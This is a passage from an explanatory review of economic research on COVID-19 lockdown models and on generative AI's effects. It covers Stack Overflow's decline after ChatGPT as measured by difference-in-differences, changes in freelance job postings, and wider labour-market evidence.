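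Economists also disagree about the US study's conclusion that lost supply mattered more than lost demand. According to the Economics Observatory, evidence from other countries often suggests the opposite. For example, Swedish households cut their spending by almost as much as Danish ones, although Denmark had a much stricter lockdown. An accurate forecast for one quarter in one country is decent evidence that the method can predict the size of a sudden shutdown, but weak evidence for the model's account of why output fell. It also provides very little evidence about slower changes such as automation, where firms have years to adjust prices, wages and ways of working.

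### Lives and jobs in New York

During the pandemic, people argued about whether governments needed to close businesses, or whether frightened customers would stay away by themselves and do less economic damage. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pangallo, Aleta et al., 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*), again co-authored by del Rio-Chanona, compared the two by simulating the first wave in the New York metropolitan area.

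This model contains 416,442 simulated individuals, whose ages, incomes, occupations and households match census data. The researchers used anonymised phone-location data to estimate who would meet whom at work and in places such as shops and restaurants, and added contacts at home and at school. Infections spread through these contacts. As reported deaths rise, people become afraid and spend less in industries where they would meet others, and those industries dismiss workers. Dismissed workers have fewer contacts, which slows the spread of the virus.

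Pangallo and colleagues fitted the model to deaths and six economic statistics, then compared it with data they had not used for fitting. Its predictions for employment in each industry had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual figures, compared with 0.69 for the supply-shock estimates alone. This comparison is a better test of the 2020 method than the early count of job losses, although the researchers replaced Italy's list of essential industries with New York's own rules. The results suggest that the first-order estimates captured a good part of the pattern and that modelling how the shocks spread improved the predictions.

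In the team's simulations, closing all non-essential businesses cut deaths by 35% and raised unemployment by 64% compared with leaving every business open. These are relative changes, not percentage points. When the team kept the closures and made people ten times as fearful, deaths fell by another 50% and unemployment rose by another 40%. Voluntary caution therefore involved much the same trade-off as closures.

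In the paper's scenarios, closing factories and building sites put many people out of work and prevented few deaths. Closing only customer-facing industries led to 36% less unemployment than closing everything non-essential, with 4% more deaths. Other figures in the paper seem to imply a smaller but still large reduction in unemployment, nearer a quarter, because in them unemployment is 22% higher when only customer-facing industries close than when everything stays open.

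Starting the measures two weeks later raised deaths by 50% and lowered unemployment by only 2%. If consumers were very fearful, the same delay raised deaths by 46% and also raised unemployment by 12%, because the bigger wave of deaths frightened customers away.

Low-income workers faced the sharpest trade-off between avoiding infection and keeping their jobs. Many of them prepared food, cleaned buildings or provided personal services, so closures and customers' fear protected them from infection at work but also left them unemployed. In the simulation of actual events, unemployment exceeded 20% in low-income areas such as the Bronx and Queens and was around 15% in high-income areas such as Manhattan. The researchers concluded that governments could direct income support to these occupations, especially if they kept construction and manufacturing open.

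The comparison between fear and closures is less certain than the finding about who lost work. New York had both at once, so the team could not measure how people would have behaved without a lockdown, and the tenfold increase in fear is an assumption. In the model, rich and poor people of the same age also have the same risk of dying once infected. If poorer people were more likely to die, the simulation understates how many of them died.

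## What happened to Stack Overflow and to paid work after ChatGPT appeared?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, programmers could ask it for help instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for software developers. Anyone can download the site's dated posts, so researchers could look for an effect within months, much sooner than one could appear in employment statistics.

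Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) that weekly posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But the weekly total had already been falling by about 7,000 a year between 2016 and 2022. At that pace, a drop of 20,000 would have taken nearly three years (the paper gives more than five, which doesn't match its own figures). The team therefore needed to estimate how many posts Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT.

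### Difference-in-differences

The team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in similar, less affected groups. They compared Stack Overflow with four other platforms. Two were programming sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, chosen because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at. The weekly data cover January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after.

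Suppose Stack Overflow's posts fall from 60,000 to 45,000 a week, leaving 75% of the original number, while a comparison platform goes from 1,000 to 900, leaving 90%. The method assumes that Stack Overflow would also have kept 90% without ChatGPT. The estimated effect is then 0.75/0.90 = 0.83, a fall of 17%. The team made this comparison for all five platforms at once with the regression

log(posts) = α_p + λ_t + β × treated + error

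where α_p allows for the usual size of each platform, λ_t allows for anything that affects all of them in a given week, such as a holiday, and "treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.163. Because posts are in logarithms, the percentage fall is 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%. The standard error of 0.058 implies a 95% range of very roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone the estimated fall was 10%, which isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

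The 15% fall is an average over six months in which ChatGPT use was growing, so the team also estimated a separate effect for each week, measured against the week before the release. Posts began to decline steadily about eight weeks after the release, and the fall had levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

These findings depend on the platforms having moved in parallel before ChatGPT. The team could check this with the weekly estimates for 2022, and the result also held when they allowed each platform its own long-run trend or started the data in January 2019.

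### Which posts disappeared?

After ChatGPT appeared, Stack Overflow seems to have lost good posts as well as bad ones. The team scored each post by subtracting downvotes from upvotes five weeks after it was posted, and the share of posts with negative scores barely changed. Votes are an imperfect measure, because they don't show whether the remaining questions were harder.

The team also ran the comparison separately for users grouped by number of earlier posts, leaving out Segmentfault because they lacked its user data. Posts by first-time users fell by 8%, compared with about 22% for users with 1–10 earlier posts, 22% for those with 11–100 and 15% for those with more than 100. The two most experienced groups cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because fewer readers would notice a good answer.

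Results also varied by programming language, with posts about Python and JavaScript falling especially fast. The team had to compare each language with its own earlier trend because the other platforms label posts differently. Across 69 topic labels, topics with more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to have larger declines (a correlation of −0.45). This is consistent with people switching to ChatGPT for topics where it had been trained on the most code and gave the best answers.

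Evidence about individual programmers is weaker. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users who had contributed before were only about 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly than similar non-users. Most respondents came through Stack Overflow's own channels, so the survey probably missed many people who had left. It also can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's behaviour.

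### Is 25% a lower bound?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound because some people on the comparison platforms used ChatGPT too. If ChatGPT reduced posts by 30% on Stack Overflow and 5% elsewhere, the method would give 1 − 0.70/0.95, or 26%. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-written posts within a week of the release, but any that evaded the ban would also make the estimate too low.

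The estimate could also be too large, because it includes the effect of anything else that hurt Stack Overflow but not the comparison platforms in those months, such as layoffs at American technology companies or the spread of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Users had also complained for years about hostile moderation. Allowing for a long-run trend corrects for a steady decline, but not for one that happened to speed up in early 2023. I would therefore treat 25% as a reasonable central estimate rather than a lower bound.

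Burtch, Lee and Chen built their comparison differently and got a similar result, a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. The agreement makes a mistake in either team's method less likely, but a problem specific to Stack Overflow could affect both estimates.

Burtch and colleagues also found no decline on Reddit, where programmers ask for help too, so a general fall in programmers' need for help is unlikely to explain Stack Overflow's decline. But ChatGPT was just as available to Reddit users, so something about Stack Overflow, perhaps its impersonal format or its moderation, probably made people more willing to leave.

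The studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall among new users, the group that changed least in the 2024 paper. In a later University of Auckland study, Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

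### Stack Overflow since 2023

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend their comparison beyond May 2023. Good language models had become available in Russia and China, and models had improved at mathematics, so the comparison platforms could no longer show what would have happened without AI. Later figures are therefore simple counts. These, from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), cover questions only:

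| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

By September 2026, Stack Overflow had 969 new questions in a month, down from 109,120 in November 2022, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Recent monthly counts are rough. For June 2026, PPC Land gives 1,076 and KIberblick 1,705, although both used Stack Overflow's public database. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably steeper.

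Nobody has shown how much of this collapse AI caused. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, and people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer. But the timing makes AI the most likely main cause. The share of developers in the site's survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow predicted in 2023 that generative AI would create more developers and bring them to the site with new questions.

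### Are language models using up their own supply of data?

Companies trained their models partly on public answers written by people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that when users take their questions to a chatbot instead, only the chatbot's owner keeps the exchange, which leaves less new public text for training. Text written by models is a poor replacement, since early experiments found that training on it can make later models worse. The owner of a popular chatbot can still learn from its users' conversations, but new competitors can't, so the market may become more concentrated. People without access to good AI also lose a free source of help.

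The decline in Stack Overflow questions hasn't so far stopped models from getting much better at programming, probably in part because developers can train a model by running its code and checking whether it works. Companies can also buy data, as OpenAI did through its 2024 partnerships with Stack Overflow and Reddit. The loss of data may matter more for subjects where a computer can't check the answer, or for new tools that people have written little about.

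Stack Overflow's head of community rejected the idea that knowledge is disappearing, saying in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that critics were confusing this with a change in how people get to it. That is fair for the archive, which still holds roughly 24 million questions, but it doesn't explain where public answers to new problems will come from. In 2024, the researchers were somewhat reassured by the smaller declines for niche programming languages. But the whole site now gets under 1,000 questions a month, so few discussions of those languages can have survived there.

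The concerns about competition and public access apply even if models don't get worse, because a company could keep improving its chatbot with private data while everyone else lost the public record.

### What happened to freelance work?

Stack Overflow's contributors are volunteers, so its decline doesn't show whether anyone lost paid work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), which del Rio-Chanona co-wrote with five others, looked for such losses on a large, unnamed freelancing platform. It used more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023.

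An algorithm grouped the posts by the skills that clients asked for, and after some merging by hand the team had 116 groups. They sorted these by what language models could do when ChatGPT came out:

- **Substitutable** (12 groups): someone without expertise could use a model to do the work about as well as an expert.
- **Complementary** (59): the work still needed an expert, but a model could at least halve the time it took.
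- **Unaffected** (45): a model gave only limited help.

Two of the researchers labelled the groups independently and kept 55 labels they were confident about. They then wrote instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the rest, and reviewed its answers. GPT-4o matched 93% of the confident labels, but the team had used those same labels to choose the instructions, so its accuracy on the harder cases may be lower. The team also did the labelling in 2024, when people already had some idea which jobs had suffered.

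The team again used difference-in-differences to compare the first two categories with the unaffected one. Posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work, partly because posts in the unaffected groups grew by 17%. Substitutable posts themselves therefore fell by about 11%, since 1.17 × 0.76 is about 0.89. The team reported a fall of 7% because they subtracted 17 from 24 instead of multiplying the two changes.

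The abstract's widely quoted fall of "20–50%" for writing and translation is a range across individual skill groups. Blog writing, the largest affected group, fell by 20% and translation between Western European languages by 23%. Property descriptions and other real estate writing fell by 52%, and "About Us" pages for websites by 59%. Fiction, editing and some Spanish translation did not decline significantly. These estimates for single groups are less reliable than the average, because some groups were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT.

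Complementary work did not change significantly overall, but posts for chatbot development nearly tripled. Machine learning grew by 24% according to the abstract and 29% according to the results section. Complementary posts seeking novices fell by about 15%, although they had made up only 8% of the category. In substitutable work, the clear losses were in jobs lasting three weeks or less.

Applicants per post rose by about 22% in substitutable work, mainly because there were fewer posts. Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly, but the team had no data on what freelancers were actually paid. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence creates jobs for freelancers* reports that del Rio-Chanona described the results as more balanced than the fears of mass redundancies. Her description is fair for the platform as a whole, but less so for translators.

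Estimates from other platforms vary with what researchers measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues estimated that the value of transactions fell by 31.5% in the affected markets (*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, 2023). Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork and found much smaller losses for writers, about 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower earnings.

More recent data suggest that the decline in writing work continued. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between early 2023 and early 2025. In 43 of 63 categories, demand changed as it would if ChatGPT were simply replacing freelancers. Work that people often did with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, and work they seldom did with it gained share. The other 20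 categories changed in the opposite direction, so heavy use of ChatGPT for a kind of work doesn't reliably predict a loss of freelance jobs.

### From faster tasks to fewer jobs?

Freelance platforms cover a small part of the labour market, and a client can stop buying blog posts far more easily than an employer can dismiss staff. The 2025 review *AI and jobs*, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, therefore draws on several kinds of evidence. The newer exposure scores it compares tend to be higher for well-paid occupations, but the most exposed occupations differ from score to score. Marine engineers and astronomers rank near the top on a score based on patents, while survey researchers and interpreters rank near the top on one based on what language models can do.

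In controlled trials, using AI typically raised productivity by 20–60%. In one, 453 professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster and got better marks, but more than two-thirds handed in its text unedited, which an employer might not need a professional to do. Gains in real workplaces were usually smaller, at 15–30%. Customer support agents using AI resolved 15% more issues an hour, and novices gained most.

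Results on harder tasks were mixed. Management consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities. Among 640 small business owners in Kenya, AI advice raised revenue by about 15% for the strongest performers and lowered it by 8% for the weakest. These experiments used models that are now well outdated, and only 5 of the 18 controlled trials focused on complex work.

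Whether employment rises or falls also depends on how much more customers buy. The review concluded that the overall effect on jobs was unresolved. It reported a 13% fall in junior hiring, among people aged 22–25, at US companies that had adopted AI. In Denmark, the effects were smaller than 1%.

Research published in 2026 hasn't settled the disagreement. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored each by how much generative AI could speed up the job's tasks. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. They attribute 52% of the decline since late 2023 to employers advertising different jobs and 39.5% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs. Adverts don't measure job losses, and a hiring slump in technology could have shifted the mix away from exposed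 jobs. Wang and colleagues cite payroll research that found employment falling in the most exposed occupations relative to others. They also cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who argue that weak entry-level hiring may reflect the wider economy rather than AI.
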